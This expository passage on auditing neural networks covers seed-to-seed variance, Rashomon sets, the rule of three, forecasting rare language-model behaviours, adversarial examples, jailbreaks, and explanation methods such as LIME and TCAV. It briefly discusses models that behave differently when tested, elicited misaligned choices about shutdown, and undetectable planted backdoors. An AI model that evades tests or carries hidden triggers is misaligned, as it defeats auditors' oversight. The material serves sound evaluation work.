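Jordan's main result is that a higher test score in one training run than in another does not necessarily mean a better network. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They averaged 94.42% on the test set, and a few lucky seeds exceeded 95%. But when he split the test pictures into halves, the quarter of the networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so the lucky seeds had not produced better networks.

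Which pictures a network gets wrong does vary. One picture was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%, and the two results were close to independent, like separate coin flips. For a yes-or-no task, Jordan derives a simple approximation for how much the test score will vary from run to run even if all the runs are equally good:

variance of the test score ≈ error rate / 2n

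where n is the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points on 20,000 examples and 1.6 points on 200. So a stratified test on a group of 200 patients will show a much wider spread than the full test set, even if the seed makes no real difference to that group. Anyone who reports a spread between seeds on a small subgroup should compare it with this figure first.

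This is consistent with the argument about underspecification, and in one way supports it. Runs of a stable procedure are almost equally good on data like the training data, so the held-out test can't be used to choose between them. On data that differ from the training data, Jordan found real differences between runs, and he says the reason is unknown. He also found an exception where runs differed even on data like the training data. When he trained the larger version of BERT 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, true accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two points.

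### Language models trained more than once

Developers rarely train a large language model from scratch twice because of the cost, so the best public evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size mostly had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, except for two of the largest, whose loss had jumped during training.

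Their individual answers were much less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. It settled at about 0.5. If the models chose each of four options equally often, that would mean they gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. These models were weak and must often have been close to guessing, so better ones would probably agree more.

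There is some evidence that larger models behave more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the next-word predictions of larger models grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of 1,500 models in a clinical setting, reports fewer conflicting predictions when greater capacity improves accuracy. But Fehlauer's team also found weaker agreement for rare words than for common ones. Scale seems to help least where training data are sparse, which is also where hidden failures are most likely.

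Safety training does not remove the differences. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 one-billion-parameter models the same training to refuse harmful requests, then recorded which requests each model failed to refuse. Models that shared a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, failed on nearly the same requests. Models from different pretraining runs on the same data failed on noticeably different requests. Using different data as well increased the difference only slightly.

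When Chang's team repeated a pretraining run with its original seed, tiny differences in the processors' arithmetic still led to a different model. Its failures resembled the original's only slightly more than those of a model trained with a new seed did. A developer who records the seed therefore can't count on getting the same model back.

Later stages of training also add variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same ordinary instruction data in several separate runs. In the most extreme case, its score on a harmfulness benchmark was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining with a new seed moved the score on a 1,000-question benchmark by roughly twice the usual margin of error of 3.4 points. That margin accounts for the choice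 of questions but not the choice of training run.

### What an approval covers

An auditor who approves a trained model has examined one member of F*. If the company runs the same procedure again next month, the new model may have the same held-out score but fail a stress test that the old one passed. Updating a model carries the same risk because it involves more training, with its own random choices. The approval should therefore name a particular set of weights, and the stress tests need repeating whenever the weights change.

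An audit of one model can still give a rough idea of the next model's failure rate, but it is a poor guide to that model's particular failures. In Chang's experiment, the training data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, but had little influence on which requests they failed to refuse. Even the rate is uncertain. When Chang's team compared two datasets using one model from each, the comparison ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time.

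An auditor could instead examine the training procedure by testing several models it produces. In the example with two weights, half of all runs go wrong, so a shifted test on five runs would catch at least one bad model 97% of the time. If only one run in 20 went wrong, testing five runs would catch a bad model 23% of the time. Training several language models takes a lot of computation. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained ten models with seven billion parameters each, which is small by current standards, and used about 15,000 hours of processor time per model.

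A company could also train many models and release the one that does best on the stress tests. This is reasonable, but as with Jordan's lucky seeds, the winner's lead may be partly noise, so the final check has to use stress-test data that wasn't used to choose the model.

### Sets of good models as a resource

Some researchers welcome the abundance of good models. The statistician Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four accounts of a murder are all plausible. F* is also known as a Rashomon set. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* with data on whether people will repay a loan. They measured each model's reliance on a variable by scrambling that variable and seeing how much the model's loss grew. A value of 1.18 means the loss grew by 18%.

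| Type of model | Test accuracy | Reliance on an external risk score | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies are within each other's margins of error, but each model relies most on a different variable. This is probably a milder form of the x₁ = x₂ problem, since the variables in a credit record overlap, so a model can get much of the same information from any of several.

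Rudin and colleagues propose computing every model whose score is close to the best and letting people choose among them. For small decision trees, programs can now list them all, often within minutes. A court or a bank could then look for one that also treats groups equally or never lowers a person's score for paying off a debt. In the cases Rudin's team has in mind, this takes more computing time than finding a single model but sacrifices little or no accuracy.

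The method does not carry over to deep networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that finding the exact set is generally intractable for a neural network. Researchers usually use a sample instead, which *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes as a stand-in for a full set that nobody can compute. A sample of retrained networks contains only the models that the training procedure tends to reach. Choosing from a set also requires somebody to say what the model should do beyond scoring well, which nobody had specified.

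Teney's team tries to get around the first problem by training several networks together under a constraint that makes them compute different functions. The networks find predictive features that ordinary training ignores, and the team combines these features in a single model, which did better on shifted data. The method requires training more than one network and adding a second constraint to stop them from finding differences that are meaningless in real images.

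Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that an institution with many good models can switch to another without retraining when an attacker or auditor finds a weakness in the one it has released. However, each additional model it discloses reveals a little more about the training data, which weakens privacy. In experiments with the COMPAS data, an attacker could reconstruct the records more accurately from a more diverse collection of models.

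### Averaging the models

Another response is to average the outputs of several networks, called an ensemble. In one of Jordan's experiments, single networks averaged 87.5% accuracy and a large ensemble of them reached 91.2%. The share of networks that choose a label also indicates how likely it is to be correct, at least on data like the training data. Among pictures that 30% to 40% of the networks labeled "cat", about 30% to 40% were cats. Training and using an ensemble both take more computation as the number of networks grows.

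Over many runs, w₁ − w₂ averages about zero, so an ensemble of the two-weight models outputs roughly zero when x₂ = −x₁. That answer is wrong, but the individual models' outputs differ widely, and a monitoring program could use this spread to send the case to a person.

This works only because the runs differ. If the network from the stars and moons example learns to sort by position with every seed, a hundred copies will agree on both the held-out pictures and a star in the wrong corner.

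## Failures too rare or too specific for a test set to contain

One picture of a star in the wrong corner is enough to show that a network sorts shapes by position. Other failures are so rare, or depend on such specific inputs, that a test set of ordinary size probably contains no example of them. A model with such a failure can get a perfect score on test data that closely match its use and still fail many times a day once millions of people use it.

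### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all inputs, and an auditor tests it on n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor does see none, p could still be above zero, and the usual convention is to rule out only those values of p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

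(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who runs 1,000 tests without a failure can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, using what statisticians call the rule of three. A model that fails at that rate would fail three million times in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

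The 0.3% is an upper bound. The true rate may be far lower and still matter. A model that fails once in 10,000 queries has about a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-query test without a failure, but would fail about 100,000 times in a billion uses.

If n tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million requires three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

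### Ten billion hours without a failure

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli gave the example of a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average time to failure is 10/10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies side by side would still wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. By the rule of three, they would need to run the copies three times that long without a failure to confirm the target with 95% confidence.

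Such strict targets follow from the number of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with many critical systems. If one of those systems has a failure rate of one per 10⁹ hours, the fleet has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of that system over 30 years.

Fixing bugs as testing finds them doesn't solve this problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program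 less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't is another long run without failures. This is at least as true of retraining a network, which can change its behavior on any input.

Another hope was redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in 10,000, and the failures are independent, then two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in 100 million. In experiments, the gain was much smaller. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

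Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for what a clean run is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Similarly, a system that has answered 1,000 queries without failing has about a one in a million chance of answering the next billion without failing. The formula assumes that every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, which is open to dispute. Someone with good reasons to expect a very low rate can claim more, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

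A language model can be tested faster than a flight computer, because test time depends on how fast testers can supply inputs. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day could meet the same target in 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Developers can run a language model on many queries at once, so a few million tests are feasible. But a person or another program still has to judge whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

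### When the test differs from the use

Like any held-out score, the 3/n ceiling applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for software generally. They require test cases to be statistically representative of what the program will receive, and a figure from one environment does not carry over to another. The reliability of an operating system, for example, varies greatly from site to site.

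Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on 1,000 queries, ten of which are legal questions, and finds no failures. The ceiling on the failure rate is 0.3% for the whole mixture. For legal questions, n = 10, and solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives a ceiling of 26%. A law firm that buys the chatbot should use the 26% figure. If the test contained no legal questions, it would give no ceiling for them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists use the rule of three in the same way. When a side effect never appeared in a trial, they calculate a limit on its frequency for all the patients or separately by age and sex.

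The tests also have to be independent. If the 1,000 queries are 100 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect whether the model fails, the auditor has effectively run only 100 tests, and the ceiling on the failure rate is 3%. If a model can recognize a test and behaves differently in one, the results may not represent its behavior in use, even when the test queries perfectly match the users' queries.

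### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 queries

Jones's team, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a test that turns up no failures. A language model's answer is partly random, because the program that runs the model picks each token according to the probabilities the model assigns. A query that got a harmless answer in a test might therefore get a harmful one on the thousandth try. The team defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that an answer to it shows a specified behavior. Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred will both usually pass a single test, but the second is much more likely to produce the behavior if it is asked repeatedly.

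If the behavior is producing one particular sentence, the researchers can calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. This takes one pass through the model, even if the probability is one in a million. For looser definitions, such as any answer with usable instructions, they have to sample many answers to each query, and 100 samples will seldom reveal a behavior with a probability far below 1%.

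The forecast concerns the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one lies at roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst will be near the level that one in 100,000 reaches, which the test is too small to show. To extend the trend, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score,

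ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so a straight line through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The method assumes that among the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, then S(ψₙ) = 1/n. Substituting this gives −log n = aψₙ + b, and therefore

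ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

(The formula in the paper has −b where this one has +b, but −b does not follow from the step before it.) The researchers convert the forecast score ψ back into a probability using p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22, so a tenfold increase in n raises the score by 0.405. If the scores follow a straight line, each further tenfold increase adds the same amount.

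| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behavior about once in 60 tries, although a test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing. (With the sign as printed in the paper, the same data would give 99.6% instead of 1.7%.)

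The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that largest value approaches one of three types. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which

S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. For high scores, the quantity e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) is tiny. Since 1 − e^(−ε) is very close to ε when ε is tiny, log S is close to −(ψ − μ)/β, which is a straight line with a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The theory does not show that elicitation scores belong to this type and not one of the other two. The researchers support the choice with an analogy to the way a language model's loss falls as training continues, and otherwise rely on how well the forecasts turn out.

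### How good the forecasts are

To check the forecasts against the real worst case, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of misuse. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each small test set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time.

The share was 72% over all the combinations of sizes they tried, some with only 100 test queries. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the misses must often have been large. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for safety than ones that are too high, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

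The researchers also tested ordinary instructions, not just misuse. They gave a model 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer uses to adapt a model to a job, and asked it multiple-choice questions such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

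With a forecast accurate to within a factor of ten, a developer can tell whether a problem will probably appear in the first week or never. But the forecast depends heavily on a few queries. If the top 0.1% in the example had reached 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would be 0.27%, about a sixth of the original. The team also tested deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, while a day's traffic is a million or more times the size of a 1,000-query test set. They think the line would continue, but nobody has checked, because checking would take billions of queries.

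The danger can come from many queries combined as well as from the single worst one. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one answer shows the behavior is 63%. The team forecasts this combined risk separately, as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Like the rule of three, the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source. This assumption may not hold, because attackers change their queries when the first ones fail and users find new purposes for a model. Someone must also define the behavior before measuring its probability, so the method can forecast how often a known kind of failure will occur but cannot reveal a kind that nobody has thought of.

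### Right once and right every time

Deep learning systems also have small probabilities of failing at easy, harmless tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure these probabilities. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. To answer one question, a model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the color of the third letter in each word on a neon sign.

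The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers counted a group of question variants as passed only if a model was consistently right on all of them across repeated tries, those five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The difference was much larger for weaker models. One model got nearly every group right at least once but was consistently right in under a fifth of them.

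A single-try score of 97% could mean that a model always fails on 3% of the questions, or that it fails 3% of the time on every question. In the first case, a user can learn which questions to avoid. In the second, any question can produce an error, and a job that needs 20 correct answers in a row will succeed only 54% of the time if the errors are independent. The best five models were right at least once in every group, which shows that their failures on this exam were mostly occasional errors on things they could do.

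The scores do not measure how often these models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

One answer per question is therefore too few for an audit. Repeating questions takes more compute, but it distinguishes rare lapses from permanent gaps and provides the elicitation probabilities needed for a forecast.

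### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

The rule of three and the forecasts both treat inputs as random draws. Someone who wants a model to fail will choose the input instead, so even a failure rate of one in a trillion gives little protection.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed how easy this is in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network give the image that label. The search uses derivatives, as training does, but adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. They called the results adversarial examples, and produced one for every image they tried on every network they studied. They made Krizhevsky's 2012 network label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" by changing the pixels by an average of 0.65% of the brightness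 range. The altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person.

A set of results on handwritten digits shows why ordinary testing misses this. The network in question got 2% of unaltered test digits wrong.

| Change to the test digits | Typical change per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 1 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% |
| Change chosen for this network | 0.062 | 100% |

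Small random disturbances hardly affect this network, but equally small ones chosen to cause errors affect it greatly. An auditor who tested it only on noisy digits would wrongly conclude that small disturbances of any kind hardly matter.

A calculation with a single weighted sum helps explain the gap. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker who raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.06 and lowers the others by 0.06 moves the score by 784 × 0.06 = 47. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by √784 × 0.06 = 1.7. The attacker's change is therefore 28 times as effective, and a random change has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of moving the score even a quarter as far. With 150,528 input values, as in Zeiler and Fergus's network, the factor is 388 instead of 28. *Explaining and Harnessing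 Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues along these lines that networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like weighted sums, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their nonlinearity.

Szegedy's team suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet there is one close to virtually every test image, much as there is a fraction close to every number. They said they did not know how common these examples are.

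The same changes can also fool other networks. Szegedy's team trained two networks on separate halves of the digits. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the images altered to fool the first, and 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. With random noise of that size, it misclassified 2.7%. An attacker can therefore use an attack prepared on one network against another without seeing the second one's weights, although with less success. The result is also puzzling, because if adversarial examples were accidents of one network's weights, a network trained on different pictures should not share them.

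### Predictive features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that really do predict the label, and that a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy.

To make this exact, they consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature f whose value has an average of zero and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst small change δ to each image:

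E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attack can push its average below zero. Suppose that y · f(x) averages 0.3 and that an attacker can lower it by 0.9. The feature helps on normal images but points to the wrong label on altered ones, where the average is −0.6. The ordinary loss rewards any useful feature and has no term for robustness.

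The team's main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify normal images. It used CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet:

1. The researchers trained a network in the ordinary way.
2. They took each training picture, say a dog, and chose another class, say "cat". They then altered the picture very slightly until the network classified it as a cat.
3. They changed the picture's label to "cat". To a person, the new training set is a collection of dogs labeled "cat", ships labeled "frog" and so on, with nearly every label wrong.
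4. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new network on normal, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

They did this in two ways. In the first, they chose the new class at random for each picture, so what a person sees has almost nothing to do with the label. In the second, they followed a fixed rule, such as always changing "dog" to "cat". The visible features are then misleading, because a network that learns to call dog shapes "cat" will get every dog in the final test wrong.

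| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The new networks had never seen a correctly labeled dog, yet they recognized real dogs much more often than that. Only the tiny alterations linked the training pictures to the right classes, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in normal pictures of cats, dogs and ships and help to identify them.

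A companion experiment tried to remove such patterns. The team started with a network that had gone through adversarial training, which minimizes the loss on the worst small change to each image instead of on the image itself:

E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

For every training picture, the researchers took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network's second-to-last layer as the training picture did. The adjusted pictures should contain mainly the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on them with ordinary methods had good accuracy on normal images and also resisted attacks fairly well. When the researchers used an ordinary network instead of the robust one to make the pictures, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. The vulnerability therefore depends at least partly on the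 data, as well as on how a network learns from it.

This also explains why the same attack can fool several networks. Two networks trained on different pictures of cats can learn the same faint pattern, because it is present in cat pictures generally. Ilyas's team trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures, and attacks made against the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

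### Bugs as well as features

Other researchers replied within months, including Gabriel Goh, who showed that in the version with random classes, a small part of the accuracy comes from robust features that leak into the alterations. This objection doesn't apply to the version with the fixed rule, because robust features count against the right answer there. The scores from that version are therefore stronger evidence, even though they are lower.

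Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not carry over to other networks, and found that a network trained on them learns nothing useful. These examples are bugs in the sense that they exploit a quirk of one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) builds on the distinction, calling examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and treating them as blind spots of a particular model. An auditor might find examples that exploit non-robust features by studying the data or a similar network, but would have to look for adversarial bugs in the audited model itself.

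People can recognize meaning in some of these patterns, but not by looking at one altered picture. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small fragments of the patterns behind robust ones, and look meaningless only in isolation. Others are artifacts of the dataset with no such connection, which makes them shortcuts like the copyright tag. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations that many networks produced for the same picture. Much of the apparent noise canceled out, and in one case shapes like a frog emerged.

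The result still matters for opacity. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If half of the evidence for "cat" is a faint texture that nobody can see, an explanation that mentions only the ears and whiskers leaves out that half. Their conclusion follows if the invisible features contribute heavily to a given decision. The relabeling experiment shows that a network can learn from these features alone, but it does not measure how much they contribute to any one decision.

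### Where robustness stands

Researchers are still working out why adversarial examples exist, more than a decade after the first ones were found. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title through theory. Adversarial training helps, but it protects against the changes that the engineers specified, and it can lower accuracy on normal images by keeping the network from using features that help it classify them.

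A proof would be better than any number of tests, and Szegedy's team looked for one in 2013. For each layer of Krizhevsky's network, they calculated the largest factor by which it could magnify a difference between two inputs. If the product of these factors were small, no small change to an image could change the output much. The factors for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, so this limit rules out almost nothing. It also doesn't prove that harmful changes exist, since the real magnification may be much smaller.

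The counterpart in language models is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Jones and colleagues found that even a jailbreak that seems to fail can work if someone sends it often enough. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, models from separate pretraining runs failed on different harmful requests, which suggests that some of these weaknesses are specific to one set of weights, as Nakkiran's bugs are.

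Auditors can use an attacker's methods to search for inputs that make a model fail. This finds failures that random testing would need trillions of tries to reach. Jones's team warns that a search can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss real ones by looking among the wrong kind of inputs or stopping too early. Improving the search won't expose every failure, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain triggers planted by a model's trainer.

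## What explanations of single decisions reveal and miss

Testing can reveal a failure only on inputs that somebody tries. An auditor can also pick a single decision and look for what produced it. A post hoc explanation is an account of a decision that a separate method produces after training. The heatmaps that led researchers to the copyright tag in the horse pictures were explanations of this kind, and such successes have made many people hope that explanations will expose other hidden failures. Later evidence suggests that explanations work much better for confirming a failure someone already suspects than for finding new ones.

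### Gradients

Gradient attribution measures how much a model's score for a class would change if one pixel changed slightly. If S(x) is the score for an input x, the explanation is the list of derivatives

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

with one value per pixel. The chain rule gives all of them in a single backward pass, as in training, except that the program continues to the pixels. A heatmap of these values is also called a saliency map.

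For the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the section on equal test scores, the derivatives with respect to the inputs are w₁ and w₂. A run that ended at (0.3, 0.7) has a perfect score on every held-out test, but the gradient shows that it relies mostly on x₂, the wrong input. For this tiny model, the method gives an auditor the information they want.

A deep network has a different gradient at every input, and each one describes only small changes. This causes trouble when a score has leveled off. The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, although x is the only reason the score is high. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the derivatives along a straight path from a baseline x̄ (often a black image) to the input:

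E(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so x's contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole score.

Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of the input. A third, guided backpropagation, produces sharper pictures by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass.

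### LIME

Gradients require access to the weights. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only black-box access. It fits a simple model g, called a surrogate, to the behavior of the real model f near one input x. The surrogate is the g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ records which parts of x are still present in it. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) falls as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and Ω(g) keeps the surrogate short. For a photograph, the procedure is as follows:

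1. Divide the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. Gray out random selections of patches, many times over.
3. Record the model's output for each altered picture.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the patches to these outputs, using only a few patches, and show the ones with the largest weights.

Suppose a picture has only two patches, an animal and some snow. A model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the full picture, 0.2 without the snow, 0.85 without the animal and 0.15 without either. The surrogate 0.15 + 0.05 × animal + 0.7 × snow fits all four outputs exactly, and the explanation highlights the snow because it has the larger weight.

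Ribeiro's team deliberately built a classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

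The result is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The two mistakes already pointed to snow, and nearly half the students had noticed. The study also had no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

A second experiment used a fault that the researchers had not planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" got 94% of held-out posts right. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). When people without expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers side by side, most chose the one that did better on the web pages. But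 an auditor often has only one model to judge, which is harder than comparing two.

LIME can describe a decision only in terms of the parts of the input it removes. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches explains the label.

### TCAV

*Testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, measures whether a class depends on a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The user collects pictures that show the concept and random pictures that mostly don't. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction v in which it separates them represents the concept. For a picture x, the sensitivity of class k to the concept is

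S(x) = ∇h_k · v

where h_k is the score for the class and the gradient is with respect to the layer's activations. In the earlier example with two neurons, "red" was the direction (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the score for "fire engine" at one picture is (0.5, −0.2), then S = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28, so a little more red would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of all pictures in the class for which S is positive.

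Any set of pictures gives a direction, though the direction may be meaningless. The researchers therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

In two widely used image networks, red mattered for recognizing fire engines and stripes for recognizing zebras, as expected, but the concept "female" also mattered for recognizing aprons. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a sign of moderate disease scored as important for the "mild" grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate.

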